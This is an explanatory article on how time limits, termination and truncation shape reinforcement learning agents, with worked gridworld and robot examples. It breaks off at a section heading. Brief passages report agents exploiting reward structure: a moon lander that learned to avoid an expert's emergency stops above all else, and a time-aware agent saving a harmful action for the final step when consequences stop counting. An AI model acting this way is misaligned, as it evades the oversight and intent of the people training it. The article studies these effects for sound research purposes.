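# How time limits and episode endings shape what reinforcement learning agents do

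## Episodes, returns and value estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Training is usually divided into episodes. In each one, the agent acts until the episode ends, and then the environment resets. Often an episode ends only because it has reached a time limit. For example, Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of practice environments, includes a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, which has to hop forward without falling over. An episode ends early if the robot drops too low or leans too far. Otherwise it ends after 1,000 time steps, which is less than ten seconds of simulated time.

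Suppose 999 of those steps have gone by and the robot has one left. If only the distance reached by step 1,000 counts, it should throw itself forward, because the crash comes after the counting has stopped. If the 1,000 steps are a sample of a much longer run, throwing itself forward is about the worst thing it can do. The robot's body and the ground under it are the same in both cases, so the best action depends on whether anything after the stop counts. Stating this exactly requires a few definitions.

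### The agent and its return

At each time step, the agent receives a description of the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives an example in which an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and lands in state 15. One move later it is back in state 65 and takes action 2 again, but this time the reward is 5 and the next state is 44. The same action in the same state can therefore lead to different rewards and next states, and nobody tells the agent which action would have been best. The agent uses this experience to learn a policy, a rule that gives for every state the action to take, or the probability of taking each one.

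Training pushes the policy towards a high return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write this sum in two ways. For a task without a limit, the return at time t is

G_t = R_(t+1) + γR_(t+2) + γ²R_(t+3) + … = Σ γ^(k−1) R_(t+k), with k running from 1 to infinity.

Here R_(t+k) is the reward k steps ahead, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay. For a task that lasts T steps, the return is

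G_(t:T) = R_(t+1) + γR_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t−1) R_T = Σ γ^(k−1) R_(t+k), with k running from 1 to T − t.

The two sums have identical terms up to step T. The time-limited sum stops there and excludes any later reward or penalty, while the unlimited sum continues for as long as there is reward to collect.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99. If it never falls, its unlimited return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at every step. Its time-limited return starts just short of 100 but falls to about 63 with 100 steps remaining, 9.6 with 10 remaining, and 1 with one remaining. If the robot topples as it takes that last step, its time-limited return is still 1, but its unlimited return drops from 100 to 1.

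Recording only T steps therefore leaves out the tail of the unlimited return, which is the discounted reward after step T. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as a bias in value estimation, and addresses it by running training episodes past the nominal limit until the missing part is too small to matter. If no reward exceeds r_max, n extra steps leave a tail of at most r_max · γ^n/(1 − γ). For the upright robot, 459 extra steps bring the tail below 1, or one per cent of the full return. A fast simulator can run these steps quickly, but many more are needed if γ is 0.999.

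Discounting also limits how much the future counts, and its effect is easily confused with that of a time limit. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons to discount: it keeps an endless sum finite, and it favours speed. (With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17.) MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of course notes, points out that a discounted return equals the plain sum of rewards in a process that has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step. Such a process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or 100 for γ = 0.99. But an agent that has survived 900 steps still has 100 to go on average, as it did at the start, so discounting alone gives it no reason to behave differently late in an episode. A fixed limit does, because the time left shrinks with every step. A fixed limit also keeps the sum finite, so γ can be 1,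 though Pardo and colleagues remark that people commonly keep it lower to give early rewards more weight.

The choice between the two returns can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small environment with three routes out of the starting state. The first soon starts to give a reward of 2 per step, the second gives 10 per step after a longer wait, and the third gives 11 per step after a still longer one. Over a horizon of five steps, the routes are worth 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With no limit and γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, which makes the first by far the worst.

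### Value estimates and bootstrapping

A return is complete only when the episode is over, and the agent has to act before then. Many algorithms therefore learn a value estimate, written v(s): a prediction of the return that will follow from state s if the agent keeps to its policy. The obvious way to learn one is to play episodes to the end and average the returns that followed each state, which goes by the name of the Monte Carlo method. The other way is to learn after every single step, by treating the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state as a better guess than the old one. The target of such an update is

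r + γv(s′),

where r is the reward and s′ the next state.

Suppose the estimate for the current state is 50. The agent takes a step, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state with an estimate of 60. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. Because one step is weak evidence, the algorithm moves the estimate only part of the way to the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, it closes a tenth of the gap, and the new estimate is 51.04.

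This is called bootstrapping, which Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* defines as using estimated values of a variable to update estimates of the same variable. It lets an agent learn from unfinished episodes, but it also spreads mistakes, because an error in v(s′) goes into v(s), and from there into the estimate for the state before it. The process needs a target that doesn't depend on another estimate, and the end of the task provides one. No more reward is possible after that point, so the target is r alone. In the example above, the target would then be 1 instead of 60.4, and the estimate would fall from 50 to 45.1 instead of rising. A training program that handles the last step of an episode incorrectly therefore distorts its estimates for earlier steps too.

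A single number v(s) makes sense as a prediction only if the state contains everything that matters for what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. This is the Markov property, and an environment that has it, together with its actions and rewards, is a Markov decision process. A still photograph of the robot lacks the property because the same posture may belong to a robot on its way up or on its way down. Adding the speeds of its joints provides the missing information.

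A time limit breaks the Markov property again if the state leaves out the time remaining. If the task truly ends at step 1,000, an upright robot at step 10 has a return of nearly 100 ahead of it, while one with the same posture and speed at step 999 has a return of 1. Adding the time left to the state restores the Markov property. Chen, Ross and Youssef (2024) note in *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* that this addition always turns a fixed-length problem into an ordinary episodic one, where episodes end on reaching some final state. The reverse does not work, because an ordinary episode may be of any length.

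### Working backwards from the last step

How the best action depends on the time left is easiest to see from the end. With no steps left, every state is worth 0. With one step left, the best action is whichever has the highest immediate reward, since nothing follows it. With two steps left, the agent should weigh the immediate reward of each action together with the best it can then do in one step, a quantity already in hand. The same reasoning carries on to three steps, four, and so on up to T. Its name is backward induction. In the form that MIT gives it, the value of action a in state s with h steps left is

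Q_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q_(h−1)(s′, a′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability P, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. For n states and m actions, the calculation fills a table of n × m × h numbers, far fewer than the number of possible futures.

The simplest example in the same notes is a choice between a reward of 5 one step away and a reward of 100 two steps away. The agent should head for the 100 if it has two steps left, but take the 5 if it has only one, because it can no longer reach the 100.

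Shen (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes*, works through a case closer to the robot's. A game character moves about a grid of nine squares, with γ = 0.9. Any move made from the top right square gives a reward of 1, and any move made from the square below it gives −10. At the top right, a move up runs into the wall and leaves the character in place, where it can collect the reward again, while a move down leads to the penalty square. With two steps left, moving up is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and moving down is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. With one step left, both are worth 1, because the episode ends before the character has to make a move from the penalty square. A small bonus for moving down would make it the best action on the last step, but only on that step.

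Without a time limit, there is always a best policy that stays the same throughout, because the future looks equally long from every step. Poupart (2026), in lecture slides at the University of Waterloo, calls this contrast with the time-limited case the horizon effect. The effect requires a fixed horizon that the agent approaches, not just a short planning distance. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an agent may look h steps ahead at every step, moving its horizon along as it goes. Such an agent is short-sighted, but its policy does not change over time.

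Planning researchers already knew this. Shen dates the study of Markov decision processes to Richard Bellman in the 1950s, and working back from a final step is standard in dynamic programming, the family of methods that grew out of it. Those methods start from a known model of the environment, whereas a reinforcement learning agent generally has to learn from experience. Pardo and colleagues credit Harada's *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (1997) with first showing why a reinforcement learning agent needs a notion of time. Harada accepted that one can add time to the state and then run an ordinary algorithm for problems without a time limit, but considered this wasteful because the algorithm doesn't use what is already known about the environment's structure. Pardo and colleagues argue that the field then largely overlooked the matter for two decades, including when designing its popular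 benchmarks.

### Termination and truncation

An episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination is part of the task, as when a robot falls or the agent reaches its goal, and no further reward is possible. Truncation is imposed from outside the task, at a point where the task could have continued. The usual cause is a time limit, but Gymnasium also lists a robot going out of bounds. The two endings need different update targets. A terminal state has a value of 0, so the target is r alone. When an episode is truncated, the agent could still have earned reward from the last state, so the target should remain r + γv(s′). Pardo and colleagues call this rule partial-episode bootstrapping.

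Some tasks have no natural end, so without a time limit the agent would never start a second episode. Even where an end exists, an agent early in training may not reach it. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, mentions agents that wander in circles forever and adds that episodes of limited length are easier to process in batches. Pardo and colleagues put the most emphasis on variety. An agent that restarts often, from many different states, sees more of its environment than one that spends the same number of steps in a single long run, and is less likely to settle on a policy that works in only a small part of it. Restarting takes almost no effort in a simulator, but somebody may have to walk over and pick up a physical robot.

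Gymnasium's page for Hopper lists the 1,000-step limit as a truncation. The robot should therefore keep its balance at step 999 as if it would continue past step 1,000, although it never does in training. In a contest for the greatest distance in 1,000 steps, the same limit would have to be a termination.

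## Deciding whether the time limit is part of the task

Whoever sets up the training has to decide whether the time limit is part of the task, as in a timed match, or only a convenience for training, as in walking, because Hopper's simulator runs the same way in both cases. This decision comes before the choice of algorithm because it determines how to handle the limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent's input should include the remaining time, and if it is only a convenience, the value estimate should be carried past the cut-off.

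### Questions that settle the matter

The most useful question is whether rewards after the reset matter. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, use it to separate episodic tasks from continuing ones. A video game is episodic because nothing after the reset matters, while managing a warehouse's stock is continuing because all later rewards matter, and nobody can reset the warehouse anyway.

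If it is unclear whether the time limit is part of the task, one test is to imagine the finished agent running for twice as long as T. A chess player with twice the time on the clock should play differently, so the clock is part of the game, whereas a walking robot should just walk twice as far. The origin of T is another clue. A rulebook or a delivery deadline sets a limit that exists whether or not anyone trains an agent. If an engineer could change T from 1,000 to 800 because the computer is slow, and nobody would call it a different task, the limit is a convenience.

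A benchmark's scoring rule can mislead readers into thinking the time limit is part of the task. *dm_control* (2020) describes a widely used set of simulated control tasks that have no time limit and, with one exception, no terminal states. The stated aim is to maximize average reward over an endless run. Since nobody can measure an endless run, the score is the total reward over 1,000 steps, with at most 1 point per step. An agent that collects 990 points and then dives to the ground therefore scores well even though it has failed at the task.

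Some software lets users make this decision with one setting. In Isaac Lab, a program for training robots in simulation, the setting is is_finite_horizon, defined in *Source code for isaaclab.envs.direct_rl_env_cfg*. It is False by default, which treats the time limit as a training convenience, not as part of the task. A user whose task has a real deadline but who leaves the default unchanged will train the agent for the wrong task.

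Mixed cases are harder. Suppose a service robot cleans an office until its shift ends at six. It can't earn any reward between six and the next morning, so the limit seems to be part of the task. But the battery level, the half-cleaned floor and the robot's position carry over to the next shift. If the reward counts only the area cleaned by six, the robot has no reason to return to its charger or keep its bucket out of the corridor. One solution is to keep the end of the shift as a termination and add a final reward based on how the robot leaves itself and the office. Another is to treat the night as a single step, with the next morning as the next state.

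Wan and colleagues apply the second solution to resets in general, treating a reset as an ordinary step with a penalty, which was 10 points in their tests. They used simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible and were reset for falls and flips rather than time limits. Some agents learned from all rewards, including those after a reset, and others only from rewards up to the reset. Over 10,000 steps after training, the two-legged Humanoid trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm earned 8.01 per step and needed 164 resets when later rewards counted, compared with 6.16 per step and 1.4 resets when they did not. Most, but not all, of the other comparisons showed the same pattern.

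The faster Humanoid is better only if picking it up takes little effort. In a follow-up, when the penalty for a reset rose from 1 to 100, the number of resets fell from 215 to 2, while the reward per step, excluding the penalty, barely changed (7.64 to 7.61). For the cleaning robot too, someone has to decide how large the penalty for a bad end of shift should be.

### Two goals and three steps

Pardo and colleagues built a small environment, the Two-Goal Gridworld, in which the right behaviour depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the top right cell of the grid and 20 for reaching the bottom left. It loses 1 for every move and nothing for staying put. The episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps, and each new episode starts in a random cell. All three agents used tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of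 0.99. This method keeps a table with a value for every action in every cell and updates it by bootstrapping.

The time-aware agent had a separate table for each time step. It learned to go to the nearest goal when it had enough steps left to reach it and to stay put otherwise, because it would lose points by moving without reaching a goal. This is the best policy if only three steps count.

The bootstrapping agent treated the cut-off as an interruption and learned to head for the larger goal, worth 50, from every cell. That is the best policy if the game would continue past the cut-off. With no time limit, the larger goal is worth more even to an agent right beside the smaller one, as long as the larger goal is no more than 23 moves away.

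The standard agent was not told how much time remained, and its training program treated the cut-off as a termination. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no chance of arriving in time. This is wrong whether or not the time limit is part of the task. The agent wastes moves if the task really ends after three steps, and it settles for a reward of 20 if there is time to reach the goal worth 50.

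The arithmetic shows where this comes from. One move from the large goal, the agent pays 1, collects 50 and is finished, so the value is 49 however much time is left. In a cell further out, the agent may have one, two or three steps left, each about a third of the time. If it has one, its move is the last and the update target is −1. If it has two or three, the target is −1 + 0.99v′, where v′ is the estimate for the next cell on the way. Without a clock, all these updates go into the same entry of the table, which settles at their average:

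v = (1/3)(−1) + (2/3)(−1 + 0.99v′) = −1 + 0.66v′.

Starting from 49, this gives 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0 for the next three cells. The table compares these estimates with the correct values, ignoring the small goal.

| Moves from the large goal | Standard agent's estimate | Correct value, 3 steps left | Correct value, 1 step left | Correct value, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
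| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 |

In the bottom row, the agent needs four moves but has only three steps, so it should stay where it is. It sets out instead, because the value in its table is 12.0 for setting out and 7.9 for staying.

The fourth cell's estimate of 12.0 comes from bootstrapping as well as averaging. Two moves from the goal, 31.3 is a fair average of the returns for an agent that heads for it, which are 47.5 with two or three steps left and −1 with one. Four moves away, every attempt fails, and the average return is about −2. Bootstrapping raises the estimate because it uses the third cell's value of 19.7. That value includes episodes that started there with three steps left, enough to reach the goal, but an agent arriving from the fourth cell has at most two. Pardo and colleagues call this a leakage of value to states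 that are out of reach, and point out that Monte Carlo methods avoid it because they average complete returns.

The best policy for three steps doesn't require the agent to know how much time is left. It can follow the rule "go if a goal is within three moves, otherwise stay", because an agent that does this from the start never runs out of time. So the standard agent could have represented the right policy, but it learned the wrong one because of how its training mixed the estimates.

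### State aliasing

The cause is state aliasing, which means treating situations as the same when they differ in something important. Pardo and colleagues picture a time-limited environment as a stack of T copies, one for each time step. Every action moves the agent to the next copy, and the last copy leads only to the end. An agent without a clock cannot tell the copies apart, so the episode seems to end at random, as if every cell carried some chance of stopping it.

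This apparent chance depends on what the agent does. If the agent stays in its starting cell for a whole episode, it acts there T times and the episode stops there once, so the chance seems to be 1/T. If it always leaves that cell at once and never comes back, the episode never stops there and the chance seems to be zero. The environment is the same in both cases, but its rules appear to change whenever the agent changes its policy, so estimates from earlier behaviour no longer fit. The old experience that many algorithms store and reuse goes out of date in the same way.

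When the limit is only a convenience, the mixture of targets is the same, but the fault lies in the updates that stop at r, which should not be there at all. If the rewards are mostly positive, the estimates come out too low. (If they are mostly penalties, as in a task that costs a point per step until the goal, they come out too high, because being cut off looks like a relief.)

*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) estimates how good a robot arm's policy is from recordings in which the only signal is whether the task was completed. A robot that drops an object will often pick it up and try again until an imposed time limit ends the attempt. The recording then looks the same as one of a robot that would never have succeeded, so standard methods underrate the policy. The paper's method first works out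 values along the successful recordings. When a timed-out recording passes through a similar state, the method gives that state the same value and uses it to update the values of earlier states in the recording. A recording still counts as a plain failure only if it neither succeeds nor resembles a success at any point.

The wrong reading can change behaviour even when no reward is attached to the stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a simulated moon lander that starts training with an existing policy, while a simulated expert presses an emergency stop whenever the lander does something the expert would not. In one test, the researchers set the reward for these stops to zero, so the lander should have kept its policy. But they had marked each stop as a termination, which removes all the reward the lander could have earned afterwards. The lander learned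 to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed.

### Signs of a wrong choice in a training run

Pardo and colleagues compared agents with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks. Most of the tasks had a limit of 1,000 steps, which counted as part of the task. Both kinds of agent used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. The agents without a clock showed three problems.

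**Learning stalls as the agent gets better.** With γ = 0.99, the agents without a clock often learned as fast as those with one at first and then levelled off, as on the walking tasks Walker2d and Humanoid. Early in training, an agent falls long before step 1,000 and hardly ever reaches the limit. Once it walks well, it reaches the limit in most episodes, and the same posture then leads to very different returns depending on how many steps remain. Learning curves flatten for many other reasons, so it helps to plot the share of episodes that reach the limit next to the score. If the score stalls just as that share climbs, the limit is the first cause to check.

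**Training often diverges when γ = 1 and the agent has no clock.** Without discounting, the contradictions between returns are much larger. The upright robot's return, for instance, falls from 1,000 to 1, instead of from about 100 to 1. On Hopper, one robot actively stood still and collected the bonus for staying upright.

The most direct check is to plot the agent's value estimate against time over one good episode. On a task of balancing a pole for 1,000 steps, the time-aware agent's estimate fell towards zero as the end approached, in a straight line for γ = 1 and along an exponential curve for smaller γ. The estimate of the agent without time awareness stayed level. A flat curve is a fault only if the time limit is part of the task. If the pole should stay up indefinitely, the estimate should stay level, and a fall towards step 1,000 is the warning sign.

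### When the mistake does little harm

Agents without a clock often do quite well all the same. How much the error matters can be worked out for the upright robot from the previous section, which earns 1 per step. If its state looks the same at every step, it seems to face a chance of 1/T of being stopped each time. That has the same effect as multiplying γ by 1 − 1/T, so its estimate settles at

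v = 1/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T)).

With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the estimated value is 91, while the correct value without a limit is 100. With the same limit, γ = 0.9 gives 9.9 instead of 10, which hardly anyone would notice, but γ = 0.999 gives 500 instead of 1,000. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 50 steps, the estimate is 34 instead of 100. As a rough rule, the error is small when T is many times larger than 1/(1 − γ).

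This agrees with two of the conditions that Pardo and colleagues list, a very long limit and a small discount factor. They also mention observations that are correlated with time. A robot that can see how far it has run can roughly estimate the elapsed time, and a memory of past observations may help in the same way. This helps only if the limit is part of the task. If the limit is a convenience that the program wrongly treats as a termination, the same information probably makes matters worse, since the agent can learn that rewards stop around a certain distance.

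Experiments have given conflicting results on whether correct handling of the time limit matters when the limit is 1,000 steps. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), which drew on more than 250,000 training runs in five simulated environments, found no apparent difference, probably because the limit was so high. It recommends no special treatment for large limits. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) used the same limit with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different simulator, and found significant improvements from correct handling. They were largest for the robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more readily.

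One possible reason for the split is that an error of the same size in every state does no harm, because the agent only needs to know which action is better. The error causes problems when it is larger in some states than in others, which depends on the robot and the algorithm. Neither study confirms or rules out this explanation. Since handling the time limit correctly takes so little effort, it is safer to do so even when the limit is long.

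A short time limit can also improve an agent's results, even when the limit is handled correctly. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares a cut-off to picking up a robot that is stuck in a corner and putting it back where it can learn. In Mountain Car, a classic problem in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, early agents took a few thousand steps to finish their first episode. A later version ends episodes after at most 200 steps. The same algorithm scored much better, and varied much less between runs, with shorter cut-offs than with one of 10,000 steps. The shorter cut-offs restarted the car when it got stuck and limited how bad an episode's score could be.

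## Giving the agent the remaining time

When a task really does end at step T, the remedy for state aliasing is to add the time left to the agent's input. Pardo and colleagues call this time-awareness. The value estimate then depends on the number of steps left as well as on the state:

v(s, T − t) = E[G_(t:T) | S_t = s].

The right-hand side is the average return from step t to the limit, for an agent that is in state s at step t and keeps to its policy. The update target is

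- r, if the episode ends at this step, whether through the task itself or through the time limit;
- r + γv(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise.

If the agent doesn't know the remaining time, both targets update a single entry for an upright robot. Giving it the remaining time removes the conflict, because each target then updates its own entry. The entry for "upright, one step left" receives only r, and the entry for "upright, two steps left" receives only r + γv(s′, 1). If the robot earns 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the entries for one, two and three steps left settle at 1, 1.99 and 2.97.

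The leakage in the Two-Goal Gridworld also stops. When the agent is four moves from the goal with three steps left, it now updates from the value of the neighbouring cell with two steps left. That value is 0 because the goal is also out of reach from there. Moving toward the goal is therefore worth −1, so the agent stays where it is.

These are the same values backward induction gives, but the agent learns them from experience. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) notes that researchers typically assume the agent knows in advance how the remaining time changes, so it doesn't have to learn this.

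With T = 1,000, a table with a separate entry for every time step needs 1,000 times as many entries, and each step of experience updates only one of them. Harada objected to this waste, and his Q_T-learning algorithm avoids it. Pardo and colleagues explain that the algorithm can consider many time steps at once because the rewards and the rules of the environment stay the same throughout the episode. A move across the grid has a reward of -1 whether the agent has three steps left or one, so a single observed move is evidence about every amount of time left. Pardo and colleagues gave up these shared updates to cover tasks whose rewards or rules change during the episode. A neural network probably still avoids some of the waste, because what it learns about 500 steps left also shifts its estimate for 499.

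### The Last Moment problem

In the gridworld, learning went wrong when the agent didn't know how much time remained, even though the best policy didn't depend on it. In Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem, the best policy itself depends on the time remaining. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The episode ends after T steps.

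An agent that jumps with k steps left collects 1 for the jump and then loses 1 on each of the k − 1 steps that follow. Without discounting, its return is 2 − k. The time-aware agent learns these values in state A:

| Steps left | Jump now | Stay now, then act as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 |

It stays for T − 1 steps and jumps on the last, for a return of 1.

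A looks the same at every step to an agent without a clock. If its policy assigns a single action to A, the agent either jumps at once and gets 2 − T or stays to the end and gets 0. Jumping at once is right for T = 1, but for any larger T the best return requires staying on one step and jumping on another, which such a policy can't do. Pardo and colleagues conclude that the agent's best option is then to stay.

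Jumping at random, with the same probability at each step, hardly helps. For T = 2, a coin flip gives an average return of 0.25, slightly better than staying but far below 1. From T = 3 upwards, staying is still best, because the agent is at least as likely to jump on the third-last step, for a return of −1, as on the last step, for a return of 1. Jumping on any other step gives at most 0.

Monte Carlo learning, which prevents the leakage in the gridworld, doesn't help here either. Even if its estimates were perfect averages, the agent still couldn't time its jump. The same problem arises in any task where the right amount of risk depends on the time left. In Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars, for example, a driver may have to overtake to arrive in time.

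### Choosing the form of the clock

The simplest way to give the agent the time is to add one number to its input. When the limit is fixed, the time elapsed works as well as the time left, and the agent can count it for itself. When the limit varies, an agent that has taken 40 steps may have 10 left or 960, so Pardo and colleagues always use the time left.

The add-on in Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers* counts time up from 0, while the one in SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature*, part of a widely used collection of reinforcement learning algorithms, counts down from 1 to 0. Gymnasium's description of one setting refers to remaining steps, but its examples count up, so it's worth printing a few observations before training to check the direction.

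Most networks learn badly if one input runs to 1,000 while the others stay near 1, so people scale the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues used a range of −1 to 1 in their 2018 experiments and 1 to 0 in a workshop version a year earlier. With a fixed limit, the exact range probably matters little. With varying limits, the divisor matters. If the program divides by each episode's own limit, a reading of 0.1 means 5 steps in a 50-step episode and 100 steps in a 1,000-step one, and the agent cannot tell these apart. Dividing by the longest limit solves this. A 300-step episode then starts at 0.3 instead of 1, although an agent that has only started episodes with 1,000 steps left may not have learned what to do when it starts with 300.

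Counting steps is a good way to track the remaining time if every step takes equally long. In a simulator they do, but a robot's computer may slow down. Suppose a robot has 10 seconds for a task and trained with 100 steps of 0.1 seconds. If its steps now take 0.2 seconds, the deadline arrives when the step counter is only at 50. Pardo and colleagues therefore suggest using real clock time on robots.

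Two papers from October 2026 test the use of clock time in robot policies, though for timing movements rather than meeting a deadline. *Chronos Policy* (2026) includes a task in which a robot picks objects off a conveyor belt of varying speed. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) trains policies on observations 0.1 seconds apart and then changes the timing. Its method, which builds the measured time between observations into the policy's memory, succeeded in 77.5% of attempts with one type of policy and 73.3% with another. The best alternative that also received this measurement succeeded in 62.1% and 66.8%, so how a policy uses the clock matters, as well as whether it has one.

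Memory can partly replace an input that gives the remaining time. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could in principle count the steps and solve the Last Moment problem, but it first has to learn to count. A simpler kind of memory, such as a stack of the last four observations, can't be used to count the steps when a robot has stood still for 500 of them. Neither kind is enough when the limit changes from episode to episode, unless something in the input reveals the limit. Giving the agent the remaining time is simpler, and it makes the policy easier to diagnose because a researcher can change the number and watch what the agent does.

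### What the tests found

Evidence that knowing the remaining time matters on standard tasks goes back to Pardo and colleagues, who compared two versions of PPO on 19 tasks. The versions differed only in whether the agent received the remaining time as an input. Both used the same 10 random seeds on each task, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 1. Every task had a limit of 1,000 steps except Reacher, a robot arm task with a limit of 50. Adding the remaining time improved scores on many of the tasks, but not all, and the difference was larger with γ = 1.

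On InvertedPendulum, the pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent quickly learned the declining value, while the standard agent slowly arrived at a constant estimate. A constant estimate is harmful because PPO makes an action more likely if its outcome beats the estimate and less likely if it falls short. Suppose the estimate stays at 500 with γ = 1. On the last step of a perfect episode, the agent receives a reward of 1, which is far below the estimate. PPO then discourages the last action and, to a lesser degree, the ones shortly before it, even though none of them was a mistake.

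Researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere came to the same weakness while studying why the updates of such algorithms are so noisy. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, found that poorly fitted value estimates were a major source of the noise. They pointed out that most value functions ignore the fixed limit of the benchmarks, although little reward can remain near the end of an episode. Their alternative, the horizon-aware value function, has the form

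v(s, t) = D · r̂(s) + v̂′(s),

where D = 1 + γ + γ² + … has one term for each remaining step. The network supplies two numbers: r̂(s), roughly the average reward per step from here on, and v̂′(s), a correction for the particular state. For the upright robot, r̂ is 1 and the correction is 0 throughout. With 10 steps left and γ = 0.99, D is 9.6, which is the correct value. The network doesn't have to learn the decline at all, because the formula contains it.

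Tucker and colleagues tested this with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, on five seeds per task. The method did better than plain TRPO and two variants designed to reduce noise in other ways, and it compared favourably with feeding the time into the value function as an ordinary input. The change affects only the value function, which the agent uses in training but not when it acts. A policy trained this way therefore still couldn't solve the Last Moment problem, but the conflicting returns would no longer affect its training.

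It is harder to establish whether seeing the remaining time still helps the agent when time limits are long. The best-known negative result, in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, doesn't contradict Pardo and colleagues, because that study varied how the algorithm treats the cut-off, not whether the agent can see the time. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared agents with and without the remaining time and reports "a great impact on performance" for both PPO and soft actor-critic.

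This is more than the arithmetic suggests. The paper used γ = 0.98 for soft actor-critic, and *Learning to Locomote* gives 1,000 steps as the default limit for walking tasks in the same simulator, PyBullet. By the formula in the previous section, an agent without a clock should estimate the upright robot's value at 47.7, which is within 5% of the correct value for the first 800 steps. The errors near the end may be enough to hurt performance, or the clock may help in some other way, such as by signaling when to make each movement. I would not drop the clock from a time-limited task just because T is large.

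More recent work gives agents the time in tasks whose rewards depend on it. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) trains agents to meet formal requirements about what must happen and when. Its version of soft actor-critic gives both the policy and the value function the current time, which runs up to a fixed end of the mission. In *TARC* (2025), a robot controller receives the time along with the state and chooses both an action and how many steps to hold it. *Timely Machine* (2026) applies the idea to language models, stating the time limit in seconds and giving no reward if the model finishes late.

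### What the clock costs

A time-aware policy is fitted to the time limit it trained with. Pardo and colleagues' Hopper, trained with a limit of 300 steps, throws itself forward at the end in a "photo finish" and would fall if the simulation continued. The remaining-time input also stops being meaningful past the limit. In SB3-Contrib's version, it would drop below zero, outside the range the network was trained on. Holding it at zero would make the agent always act as if the episode were about to end. Holding it at a high value is more sensible, since the agent then always acts as if plenty of time remained, but this works only if the policy doesn't depend on the input for anything else.

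An agent given the remaining time may well learn to act on it and ignore the state. If every episode starts in the same state and nothing in the environment is random, the best policy can be a fixed sequence of actions. Pardo and colleagues count this as a possible advantage, because a fixed sequence can be easier to learn. But a robot that turns left at step 40 because it has always reached the corner then will hit the wall if it stumbles and loses three steps.

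*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) explains how such shortcuts arise. Once an agent settles on one route, features that correlate with its progress, such as timers, reliably indicate what it should do. In the main example, a signal at the start of a maze shows which of two goals is correct. The agent takes a different path for each signal, so it can then forget the signal and use its location as a shortcut to the correct goal. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other, agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal. Replacing 20% of the actions in training with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random noise was not enough in another environment.

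SB3-Contrib's add-on has a test mode that freezes the clock to check whether an agent has memorised a timetable. Its description gives the frozen value as zero, but the code sets it to 1, meaning a full episode is left. A collapse in the score suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it. In the Last Moment problem, an agent with its clock frozen at 1 never jumps and scores 0, even though it has learned the right policy. Pushing the agent off its usual path while the clock keeps running is a better test for tasks like this.

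The last drawback is that a time-aware agent, working as intended, can tell when the consequences of its actions stop counting and can save a harmful action for that moment. In the Last Moment problem, the best policy is to jump into the trap on the final step, which earns 1. If the run continues for another 100 steps, that jump brings the total to −99, while an agent that isn't given the remaining time never leaves A and still has 0.

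## Working out when risk pays near the end

In the Last Moment problem, the agent should take its risk on the last step. In most tasks, risk becomes worthwhile somewhat earlier, and a designer can often work out how much earlier before training an agent. The timing depends on why the risk is worthwhile. The agent may have little left to lose, the safe route may be too slow to finish in time, or the agent's losses may be capped so that someone else bears the rest. These causes can act together, but they need different remedies.

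### Little left to lose

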